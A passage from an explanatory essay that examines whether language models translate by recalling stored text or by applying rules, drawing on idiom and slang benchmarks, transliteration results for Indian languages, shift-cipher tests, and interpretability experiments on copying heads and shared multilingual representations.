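All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date for the best current models. More recent work covers languages with less text. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), three native speakers rated figurative translations by 19 models from 1 to 5. The best open model was Atlas-Chat 27B, which specialises in Moroccan Arabic, and the smallest model in the JAIS family averaged 1.15. Larger models did better within both families. This fits either view, because a larger model can store more idioms and also use context better.

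### When the phrase means what it says

Unlike the old translators, recent models seem to favour figurative readings of idioms over literal ones. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asked models to choose between a figurative and a literal meaning for idioms presented without context. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for the figurative meaning. It was also the best at identifying figurative meanings in context, but it recognised only 51% of literal uses. GPT-5.2 recognised 53%, and the older and weaker Mixtral, which had almost no preference, recognised 64%.

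This is probably the best evidence for lookup among the idiom studies. The model retrieves the phrase's stored figurative meaning even when the phrase is used literally, and does not use the rest of the sentence to correct the mistake. If it worked out the meaning from the whole sentence, it should not get worse at literal uses as it gets better at figurative ones.

A milder explanation is that a model could learn a general habit of preferring the figurative meaning, which is usually right because many idioms are rarely literal in ordinary text. But a habit that strong still shows a failure to use the prompt. It also counts against the version of the search claim in which a model finds text that matches the whole request, because the match here seems to depend on the idiom alone.

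### New slang and invented idioms

A model can't look up an expression that people coined after its training ended. *KoAGE* (2026) tests models on new Korean words. Given only the word, commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of those that appeared before their training cutoff and 11.1% of those that appeared later. They may have guessed some of the later words from their parts, or the words may have been in their training data before they became widespread. Lookup would produce most of the drop between the two groups. The five models compared also defined only 13% to 30% of the words from their own cutoff year, as lookup would predict.

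One sentence using the word raised the scores by about 20 points, though the models still failed to define about two-thirds of the later words. With the sentence, they exactly defined 25.8% of the later words they had failed to define from the word alone. They cannot have found those definitions under the new word in their training text, so they had to infer from the sentence which familiar idea the word expressed. This is the clearest evidence against the search claim in these studies, but the success is limited and concerns single words rather than idioms.

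The same models scored 83.3% on multiple-choice questions about how the later words are used. They did about as well on words they could not define, so choosing the right option is a poor test of whether a model knows what an expression means. GPT-4o's high scores on idioms it could not complete may therefore not show that it knew what they meant.

*Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) called it unclear whether models can generalise to unseen idiomatic expressions or have to learn each one separately. An invented idiom would be a good test if the prompt established its meaning. For example, a story could use "ironing the river" several times to mean pointless work, and the model would then translate a new sentence containing the phrase into Hindi. A correct translation could not come from a stored entry for the phrase. Without the story, the phrase would have no established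 meaning, so "calming people down" would be as good a guess as "pointless work".

*FFE-Hallu* (2026) uses invented idioms differently, by asking models whether fake Persian idioms are real. The right answer depends on memory, because a plausible fake may be grammatical and make sense as a metaphor. A model that accepts a fake has judged it by its resemblance to real idioms, as Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" would predict. But a model that had learned what Persian idioms are generally like might make the same mistake.

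### Idioms with no counterpart

Human translators can replace an idiom with one that uses the same image or a different image, copy the original, paraphrase it, or leave it out. Dankers and colleagues note that paraphrase is the most common solution when the other language has no idiom with the same meaning.

When an idiom has a counterpart in the other language, an actual search can help. Donthi and colleagues tried two ways of finding a counterpart in translations involving Chinese, Urdu and Hindi. In one, they asked a language model to suggest an idiom. In the other, they searched a collection for the idiom closest in meaning, using the kind of number lists that programs use to pair sentences across languages. People judged that the search preserved the idiomatic style better. As with kNN-LM, the outside search apparently supplied something that the model's own memory did not.

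A search of this kind can only return idioms that exist. Without a counterpart, a translator has to know what the idiom means and then find words that fit the sentence. Kim and colleagues tested how much the meaning matters, using Korean and Turkish idioms that two models had repeatedly misunderstood. The models translated them into English better when the prompt included a meaning from the researchers' collection, which native speakers had checked, than when it included one written by GPT-4o. (GPT-4o also scored the translations, though its scores agreed fairly well with people's.)

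The models therefore failed on these idioms partly because they lacked knowledge, as a defender of the search claim would expect. An idiom's meaning has to come from the training text, a dictionary or the surrounding sentence. But a model that knows the meaning and has no matching idiom still has to write a paraphrase that suits the tense, the tone and the rest of the sentence. Under the permissive version of the claim, this is a change of expression, so a good paraphrase does not refute that version, even when the exact English wording is new.

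## Is transliteration a rule the model applies or a table it recalls?

The last step of the search claim is transliteration from one script to another. A model could recall whole words, if it has seen pairs like *paani* and पानी ("water") together often enough to store them. Or it could convert each word piece by piece, using what it has learned about how letters and sounds correspond. We can distinguish the two methods only by testing the model on a word that nobody has transliterated before.

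### Thirty-two ways to spell a name

Suppose someone wants to write the invented surname Zathwen in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. There are five choices to make:

| Part of the name | Options | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Z | ज़ or ज | ज is the letter for *j*. A dot underneath turns it into *z*, but many writers leave the dot out. |
| a | ज़ै or ज़ा | The first is usual for the vowel in "bank", the second for the vowel in "father". |
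| th | थ or द | Hindi has neither of the English *th* sounds. थ, a *t* with a puff of breath, replaces the one in "thin", and द, a soft *d*, the one in "then". |
| thw | थ्व or थव | The writer can join the two consonants, or write them separately and rely on the reader to skip the short *a* between them. |
| e | वे or वै | English loanwords with the vowel in "pen" occur with both. |

The *w* and the *n* can each be written only one way, because Hindi uses व for both *v* and *w* and has an ordinary letter for *n*. Five points have two options each, which gives $2^5 = 32$ spellings. ज़ैथवेन is a sensible one, and a Hindi speaker could defend several others.

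If no page pairs Zathwen with a Hindi spelling, a model that produces a sensible one must have put it together from smaller pieces. It might still take some of those pieces from names it has stored, such as the ending of Bowen. As with idioms and sentence frames, how far this counts as recall depends largely on the size of the pieces.

Hindi words can also be spelled several ways in Latin letters. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of transliteration in language technology, lists four spellings of पानी: *pani*, *paani*, *paanee* and *paanii*. Some conversions also lose information. Without tone marks, the Chinese *shiwu* could be 食物 ("food") or 时务 ("current affairs"). No rule about letters can recover the right characters, so a model has to use the rest of the sentence to choose them.

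### Letters that the model never sees

A language model receives tokens, not letters. If the software splits Zathwen into "Z", "ath" and "wen", the model gets one number for each token, and the number for "ath" doesn't show that the token contains a *t*. A model has to learn how its tokens are spelled before it can apply a rule about letters.

Language models do learn how their tokens are spelled. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and both got over 99% right. The number that identifies each token is arbitrary, so a model can only have memorised which letters go with it. A model that transliterates by rule therefore still depends on a memorised table of spellings.

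Tokenizers designed mainly for English tend to split Hindi or Tamil words into many small tokens. According to Jayakumar and colleagues, writing such text in Latin letters can reduce the number of tokens by a factor of two to four. *RomanSetu* (2024) reports similar savings in memory and also finds that Latin-script text helped models trained mainly on English to work in other languages. This benefit suggests that the models could not convert freely between scripts themselves, though some of it may have come from the shorter token sequences.

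### Ten Indian languages

*Beyond Specialization* (Azam, Sadique and colleagues, 2025) compared general language models with IndicXlit, a program built only for transliteration. IndicXlit reads a word letter by letter, and its developers trained it on 26 million word pairs. In the test, the models had to convert about 124,000 words from Latin letters into the language's own script. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference spelling exactly.

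The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across several sets of words, including common words, foreign names and Indian names. Fine-tuning here means training GPT-4o further on nearly a million word pairs.

| Language | IndicXlit | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 46.3 | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 |
| Gujarati | 52.4 | 51.5 | 56.0 | 57.9 |
| Hindi | 58.0 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
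| Kannada | 62.9 | 58.5 | 62.8 | 62.5 |
| Malayalam | 48.4 | 43.5 | 50.4 | 50.9 |
| Marathi | 58.2 | 59.2 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| Punjabi | 38.9 | 39.4 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| Tamil | 55.1 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 62.0 |
| Telugu | 64.1 | 62.3 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Urdu | 46.1 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 57.9 |

Without any special training, GPT-4.5 beat the specialised program, IndicXlit, in every language except Kannada. Two other general models, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Large, did worse than IndicXlit in all ten languages. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

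The scores also understate how good the transliterations were. IndicXlit lost a point for writing "tennis" as टेनिस, the usual Hindi spelling, because the reference had टैनिस. GPT-4o lost a point for leaving out the dot that turns *j* into *z*. GPT-4o also made worse mistakes. It wrote the name कालपी (*Kālpī*) as कलापी (*Kalāpī*), with the long vowel in the wrong place. It converted only the first letter of "Fayetteville" to Gujarati script. When given "asieen" to write in Marathi script, it translated the word instead, producing the Marathi for "Asian".

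Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about three percentage points on average, with a gain of about seven points for the set of common words but only about one point for names. Perhaps native words follow regular conventions that a model can learn from other native words, while a foreign name's spelling depends more on its own history. The fine-tuned model, which Azam and colleagues say is particularly good at names, got 71.1% of Indian names right in Hindi, compared with IndicXlit's 60.9%, but GPT-4o had already scored 70.4% before fine-tuning.

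Azam and colleagues tested names separately, but these were real names, including places such as Texas that many Hindi pages mention, so a model could have stored their spellings. The researchers left out a set of test words designed to measure generalisation by covering a wide variety of letter sequences, because it was missing or incomplete for some languages. They also didn't test invented names. The results therefore show that general models are good at transliteration, but not whether they could transliterate an invented name such as Zathwen.

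The closest thing to such a test used 100 common words from each language with their spelling altered, such as "Teksas" for "texas". On average, IndicXlit got 17% right, GPT-4.5 26%, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o 34%. But the correct answer was still the spelling of the original word, so recognising that word helped. A model that strictly applied letter rules would keep the extra *s* in "chaurassia", a respelling of the surname Chaurasiya, and get the answer wrong. Something closer to Kambhampati's approximate retrieval would therefore do better on this test.

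### Latin letters on the way to Hindi

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of transliteration inside models writing in non-Latin scripts. They turned each layer's numbers into provisional words, as Haviv and colleagues did with idioms. When Llama 2 translated the French *porte* ("door") into Hindi, pieces of *darwaza* appeared in Latin letters before the model produced the word in Devanagari. The researchers call this "latent romanisation".

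A Latin-script piece counted as present if a layer gave it a probability above 0.1. By this measure, latent romanisation occurred in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. It appeared mainly in the last six or seven layers and was fairly rare. In most languages, a Latin form appeared at a given layer in at most about 1% of cases for the first token of a word and 20% for the last.

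This resembles the final step of the search claim, with the model choosing a word in Latin letters and then converting it. Saji and colleagues think that the Latin forms act as a bridge between a concept and the target script. But these forms were more common when a model only had to repeat a word already written in the target script, which needs no conversion. They may therefore be a by-product of storing similar-sounding pieces of text in similar ways. The experiment does not show that the model needs them.

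Saji and colleagues also took a model's internal numbers for a word written in its native script and inserted them into a different translation. Doing the same with the word in Latin letters had almost the same effect on the model's output. The model therefore connects both spellings with the same meaning, which it could do by storing word pairs or by using a rule.

Speech recognition models, which turn recordings into text, provide better evidence of a general mapping between scripts. In *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's Whisper using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. They averaged Whisper's internal numbers as it transcribed Serbian recordings in each script, then calculated the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to those numbers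 while Whisper transcribed other languages made it write them in Latin letters.

The resulting text had a character similarity of 69% to a standard romanisation for Hindi and 67% for Russian. The same method also made Whisper write Italian in Cyrillic, though with only 43% similarity. There can be very little Cyrillic Italian for a model to memorise, so this looks more like a general change of script than recall.

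The spellings also tended to follow pronunciation. For one Hindi word, a conventional romanisation program wrote *jisakaa*, while Whisper wrote *jiska*, leaving out a vowel that Hindi speakers don't pronounce. But Whisper had the sound of the word to work from. A text model has to learn when the vowel is silent from writing alone, so these results do not show that ChatGPT or Claude has a similar mechanism.

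### A script with an exact rule

A letter cipher is a kind of transliteration with only one right answer. In a shift cipher, every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. If $x$ is a letter's position, counting A as 0 and Z as 25, and $k$ is the size of the shift, the new position is

$$y = (x + k) \bmod 26.$$

With a shift of 3, the Z in Zathwen has position $25 + 3 = 28$, which wraps round to 2, the position of C. The other letters give *a* → *d*, *t* → *w*, *h* → *k*, *w* → *z*, *e* → *h* and *n* → *q*, so the enciphered name is Cdwkzhq. Moving each letter back three places recovers the original. The same rule works for any name and any shift.

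GPT-4 decoded some shift ciphers better than others. People on internet forums hide spoilers and puzzle hints with rot-13, which shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues found that rot-13 is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2, although the two are equally complicated. In their 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both decoded rot-13 much better than a shift of 2. GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot-13 message saying that something "was not exactly planned from the beginning". When the same message was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

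GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the content of the message. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the result, producing messages like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary rot-13 messages and 13% of the shuffled ones. If it had applied the rule exactly, it should have done equally well on both.

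In 2023, GPT-4 could transliterate by rule fairly well only when the cipher was popular and the message was ordinary, which is awkward for the permissive version of the search claim.

### How a rule and a guess combine

GPT-4 could still have been using the rule, but imperfectly. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{message})\,P(\text{message}).$$

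The first factor on the right measures how well a possible message fits the enciphered text. The second is the probability of that message before the cipher is taken into account. Phrase-based translation programs choose between sentences in much the same way.

Suppose the correct answer is the nonsense word STAZ, and a model gives it a fit of 0.9 and gives STAY, which differs only in the last letter, a fit of 0.01. If STAY is a thousand times as probable as STAZ in ordinary text, its total score is $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$, compared with 0.9 for STAZ, and the model gives the wrong answer. If the model instead gives STAZ a fit of nearly 1 and STAY only 0.00001, STAZ wins by about a hundred to one. The bias towards likely text is the same in both cases, but it matters much less when the model applies the rule more reliably.

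Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the separate effects of rules, memory and likely text. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B seven-letter strings to decode, with every shift from 1 to 25. Some strings were common words and others were nonsense. The prompt asked the models to write out their working one letter at a time. Each way of solving the problem predicts a different pattern:

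| How the model decodes | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Exact use of the rule | Every answer is correct. |
| Use of the rule with occasional slips | Larger shifts are harder up to 13, then easier again, because a shift of 25 can be undone by moving one place forward. |
| Memory of the training text | Accuracy is unusually high for rot-13. |
| A pull towards likely text | Common words are easier than nonsense. |

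All three models showed the last three patterns. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it didn't write out its steps, and averaged 32% when it did. It was nearly perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic but didn't reliably apply it to the alphabet.

Some of GPT-4's mistakes look like those of a system using a rule. A message with a shift of 22 can be decoded by moving each letter 22 places back or 4 places forward. For shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 sometimes used the shorter distance but moved the letters in the wrong direction. A stored list of enciphered words and their solutions would not explain this mistake.

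In the rot-13 tests, GPT-4 correctly decoded 70 of every 100 common words, but only 26 of every 100 nonsense strings. For 55 of those 70 common words, the letters in its working were wrong. The model's tendency to produce likely text could have corrected many of these errors. But the working was also wrong for 19 of the 26 nonsense strings it got right, and a model would have no tendency to produce a string like "xcbrouw".

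Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorised a second way to decode rot-13, which could correct errors in its written working. The model is very unlikely to have stored the answers, since almost nobody would have put these nonsense strings into rot-13. It probably stored something smaller, such as which letters or short fragments correspond. A model can recall a table that pairs *a* with *n* and *b* with *o*, but it also follows a rule when it applies that table to a new string. This is more than finding a passage and copying it, though the permissive search claim still covers this kind of transliteration.

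*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason, did substantially better than earlier models on many of the same tests but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways.

These accuracy figures describe models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5's later success with invented grammars suggests that the old cipher scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. If the Bayesian explanation is right, a model that decodes letters more reliably should be less affected by how likely the message is. Any remaining effect should be easiest to find in long, improbable messages with an uncommon shift. Researchers would also have to stop the model from running code, since a short program can decode any shift cipher perfectly.

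## What happens inside a model when it translates?

The cipher tests let researchers infer a model's method from its mistakes. When researchers have access to a model's weights, they can examine the calculation itself. For every token of the text, the model has a list of numbers, here called the token's state, which each layer adjusts. Haviv and colleagues read lists like these in the idiom experiments. Llama-2-7B, which appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each state.

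Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on one token's state at a time, and attention units called heads, of which Llama-2-7B has 32 per layer. Each head assigns a weight to each earlier token, takes information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights, and adds the result to the current token's state.

Researchers can read a state, for instance by converting it into provisional words, as in the work on idioms and on latent romanisation. They can also change it and see how the output changes, for instance by replacing a head's contribution with its average over unrelated text, or by transplanting a state from one prompt into another. Reading a state gives weaker evidence than changing it, because a state can contain information that the later layers never use. If a change alters the output in a predictable way, the model was probably using what they changed.

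### Heads that copy

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which are attention heads that continue the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. Suppose a prompt mentions a waxwing, a small bird, and the software splits the word into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". An earlier head has already recorded in each token's state which token came before it, so the state of "ax" shows that "w" preceded it. When "w" appears again, the induction head attends to that state and makes "ax" more likely to come next. It then does the same for "wing". This requires no knowledge of birds and works just as well on random tokens.

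*What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* calls what an induction head does a match-and-copy operation. This is about as literal a search as anyone has found inside a language model, but it searches the prompt, not the training text, which is unavailable when the model runs.

Copying one token at a time is also no use for most translation. "Potatoes" might take two tokens in English and four in French, so the tokens do not correspond. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, therefore looked for heads that copy whole words. They gave a model some random tokens followed by a word like "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, so that the word was due to come next. In a second prompt they replaced the first half, so that "waxwing" no longer appeared. They then transplanted one head's output from the first prompt into the second, at the point just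 before the word was due, and measured the effect on the word's second token, $c_2$:

$$\text{score} = P(c_2 \mid \text{with the transplant}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{without it}).$$

They averaged this over 1,024 names and phrases. The second token matters because a head that copies single tokens would promote only "w" at that point. A head that makes "ax" more likely one step later is probably carrying the whole word. High-scoring heads also tended to read from the word's last token, where earlier research suggests that models collect its meaning. Feucht and colleagues call these concept induction heads and found little overlap with the heads that copy single tokens.

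The next step was to remove each group. The model saw ten numbered words in a foreign language, then nine English translations, and had to supply the tenth. Other lists asked for synonyms, antonyms or plain repetition, and one consisted of random tokens. This is what happened in Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a word | Accuracy falls | Little change |
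| Give a synonym or antonym | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Repeat random tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Repeat an English word | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them by spelling or by meaning. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a patient described in the 1960s who, after a brain injury, could access a word's meaning but not its letters, and so read CANARY as "parrot".

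The models behaved rather like that patient when they had to repeat a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* with 32 of their token heads removed. Llama-2-7B changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B, asked to repeat a four-line Python loop, wrote a one-line program that does the same job. (The other models' attempts at the loop were wrong.)

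The separation is incomplete. It was weaker for single-token words, where copying the token is nearly the same as copying the word. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the token heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they point out that Pythia had far less training than the other three models, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated.

### How close is this to copying and then translating?

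To find out what the concept heads carry, Feucht and colleagues took the output of 80 of them from a prompt for translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian. They inserted this output while Llama-2-7B was processing a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child", which showed that the heads' output carried the word's meaning but not the language to translate it into.

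A different set, called function vector heads, carries information about the task. When the researchers transplanted the output of these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English. So the model carries the word to translate and the output language largely separately.

This supports part of the search claim, that models copy content and then adapt it. Some attention heads copy content from one place to another, and translation gets worse without this copying. Later layers then express the content in the requested language.

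However, the model takes the content from the user's prompt, as any translator has to take it from the source text. A person who translates a shopping list also carries over each item, but that isn't evidence that they looked the list up elsewhere. Nothing in these experiments corresponds to finding a passage in the training text.

A model that copied a passage and then converted it would also work in a different order. The concept heads must copy something that has already lost most of its original wording, because otherwise the Spanish word could not have come out in Chinese. The copying is therefore a simple step between two conversions, one from the Spanish word into something less tied to Spanish and one from that into a Chinese word. The removal experiments don't show whether these conversions rely on stored pairs of words. They also involve lists of single words, with no grammar to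 rearrange.

### Does Llama translate through English?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the popular idea that a model works in English and translates at the last moment. English made up 89.7% of the Llama-2 models' training text, and Chinese 0.13%. The researchers gave the models four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur*, and converted the state at each layer into provisional words. The middle layers gave "flower", and only the last few gave the correct answer, 花.

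They repeated this with German and Russian, and with 139 Chinese words that were each a single token and had a single-token English equivalent. In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had noticeable probability. The English word dominated from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word from layer 71. The pattern was similar when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation.

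Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers of Llama-2 work with concepts rather than with an English translation of the input. In their view, these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because so much of the model's training data was English.

A small example shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a state has only two numbers, one for how strongly it represents the meaning "flower" and one for language, where positive is English and negative is Chinese. Let the numbers for the word "flower" be $(1, 1)$ and those for 花 be $(0.6, -1)$, so that the English word has the stronger link to the meaning. To score a word, the model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. A state of $(5, 0)$ represents the meaning and no language at all, and it gives

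$$\text{flower: } 5 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 5, \qquad \text{花: } 5 \times 0.6 + 0 \times (-1) = 3.$$

After softmax, "flower" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as 花, although the state contains nothing about English. If the last layers then change the state to $(5, -2)$, the scores become 3 and 5, and 花 is 7.4 times as probable as "flower". Someone reading the provisional words would wrongly conclude that the model had gone through English.

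Some evidence supports this reading. By the researchers' measure, states in the middle layers were only about 20% as closely aligned with the vocabulary as a typical word is. Most of what these states contained therefore had no direct bearing on the next word, in English or any other language, and the method cannot detect it.

### Moving a concept between languages

Transplants give a more direct test. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, took a prompt that asked Llama-2-7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another that asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

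| Layer of the transplant | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

A transplant in the early layers changed nothing, because the state did not yet contain anything specific to the task. By layer 12 the state contained the language of the answer but not the word, so the model produced *limone*, which was not the correct answer to either prompt. By layer 17 the state contained both the language and the word.

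This reverses the order in the search claim, where the content comes first, but it is only a weak objection because a program could note the requested language before looking anything up. Dumas and colleagues also mention that Constanza Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models answered factual questions.

The more important question was how the model connects the languages. It might have a representation of "book" that is largely independent of language, plus a way of expressing it in each language. Or it might represent the German and Russian words for "book" separately and have a way of getting from each language to every other, much like a collection of phrase books. For 20 languages, the first arrangement requires 20 sets of output words, and the second requires $20 \times 19 = 380$ sets of word pairs.

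Dumas and colleagues separated the two by averaging. If the state for a concept $C$ in language $\ell_i$ is a sum of a concept part and a language part, $z_C + z_{\ell_i}$, then the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

Averaging across German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian keeps the concept intact but blurs the languages together. If the model had only phrase books, averaging their entries would produce an incoherent mixture that belongs in none of them.

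The researchers averaged the states for the same concept over prompts with those five input languages and inserted the average at the position of the French word. This made Llama-2-7B more likely to give the right Chinese word than inserting a state from a single prompt did. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the mixture of languages was responsible. The result also held in other models, including the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

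This is good evidence against the idea that models keep a separate phrase book for each pair of languages. It agrees with the finding by Brinton and colleagues that one number for the source language and one for the target predict most translation scores. However, Dumas and colleagues tested simple, familiar concepts, and did not test words that lack a close equivalent in other languages, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

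### English or neutral?

Whole sentences show the same overlap. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared four models' internal states for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. In every model, a sentence's state was closer to its translation's than to an unrelated sentence's, most clearly in the middle layers.

In the same study, the middle layers of the English-dominated Llama models resembled English even when the input was Chinese. The middle layers of Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese text, resembled Chinese even when the input was English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mixture of languages, showed no clear preference, and its middle layers mostly gave symbols with no obvious meaning. Translations were still close together in BLOOM, so a model can have a shared space that doesn't resemble any one dominant language.

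The shared space affects what the models write. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's states for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's states while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. The continuations became more positive, and the English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents.

Researchers still disagree about how neutral the space is. Schut and colleagues (2025) argue that it leans towards English for some tasks. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports shared representations, but describes the final layers as decoding from a "pivot language". Its experiments show that the proportion of English in the training data affects these representations, which fits the contrast between Llama and Baichuan.

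The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The evidence supports a shared representation that is biased towards whichever language dominated the training data. Nobody has shown that a model composes an English sentence internally and then translates it, or that the shared representation treats all languages equally.

The English-looking states come from readings of one upcoming word at a time, and they don't show any English passage. They therefore don't establish that a model answers a Korean question by turning it into English words, searching its English text and translating the answer. Such a search would explain Grosse and colleagues' finding that English documents influence a large model's Korean answers.

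A newer method improves the readings without settling the argument. Converting a middle layer's state directly into words assumes that the numbers mean the same thing in every layer. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which corrects for this. They measured how a small change to the state at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at that token and later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts to get a table, $J_\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling step, the provisional probabilities are then

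$$\text{softmax}(E\, J_\ell\, h^{\ell})$$

instead of $\text{softmax}(E h^{\ell})$. The corrected method gives meaningful words in earlier layers, where the older one gives noise. Some of the apparent emptiness of the first 40 layers in the largest Llama-2 may therefore have been a fault of the instrument. But the new method still describes a state mainly by listing single tokens, and a token nearly always belongs to some language. A perfectly neutral concept would still come out as an English or Chinese word.

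### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. A single unit in a model usually contributes to many unrelated things, so they built a substitute for the feed-forward layers out of 30 million features. Each feature is active on relatively few texts, which often have something recognisable in common, such as a reference to Texas. The researchers then worked out which features had activated which others to produce the answer.

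Much the same features represented "small" and "opposite" in all three languages, and together they led to features for "large". Other features represented the language and directed the answer to "big", *grand* or 大. To check this, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in the original model. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features, the model gave words meaning "small" in each language. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, it gave words for "cold". The replacement features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. Changing the language features changed the language of the answer.

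English still had an advantage. The shared features acted more directly on English words, while French and Chinese words depended more on features specific to those languages. Larger models also seem to share a larger proportion of their features between languages. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that this proportion was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

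Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. They also acknowledge that the substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly. The method takes where each attention head reads as given, so it can't explain why a head reads from one word instead of another. The copying heads that Feucht and colleagues studied are distinguished by where they read.

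Studies using other methods support this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models use the same circuit for the same grammatical process in English and Chinese. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studies a common fault in which a model switches to another language halfway through an answer. It identifies small groups of neurons that help the model keep to the intended language, and concludes that the process of keeping to a language interacts with another process that represents the meaning.

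### Could the shared space be a search index?

A defender of the search claim can accept all of this and still reply that the model's store is indexed by meaning, with the shared space as the index.

An index needs keys and items. In a library catalogue, the keys are subject headings and the items are books. Here the key would be the meaning of the request, and the item would be all or part of a passage from the training text.

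The shared space could supply the keys, because translations have similar states in it. But a useful key must also distinguish "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" from "Evelyn sold Eleanor the cake". Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing models' states for such sentences with their states for formal summaries that list the seller, the buyer and the thing sold. The state for a sentence was closer to the state for the correct summary than to the state for a summary with the two names swapped, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

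None of these experiments found stored items that the model searches and copies. The concept heads take their content from the prompt, and the transplants produce a word or a short definition. Nobody has traced an internal state from the shared space to a stored passage that the model then adapted.

A model could still translate single words with an index that has an entry for each concept, such as "book", and lists *libro*, 书 and so on under it. With 50,000 concepts in 50 languages and five bytes per word, the words would take up 12.5 megabytes, while a model with 7 billion weights can hold about 3 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per weight. The averaging experiment rules out separate phrase books for every pair of languages, but not a single dictionary organized by concept. The experiments on opposites don't rule it out either, since "hot" and "cold" are a familiar pair that a model could store.

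Such a dictionary would not fit the search claim, because its entries are not passages. The model would have had to assemble each entry from many texts, some in only one language. To translate a new sentence, it would still have to combine the entries using the rules of grammar, as GPT-5 did with the invented languages.

Models also use these representations for more than finding things, unlike a catalogue number, which is only good for finding a book. Dumas and colleagues inserted their averaged states into a prompt that asked for a definition, and the model wrote definitions about as good as those it gave when it saw the word itself. So the model could use the same state to translate a word and to define it. The July 2026 paper argues more generally that many operations in a model can draw on a common set of representations. Someone who thinks models only search and copy could still say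 that each operation consults its own table. That is hard to rule out for common words, because dictionaries define them all.

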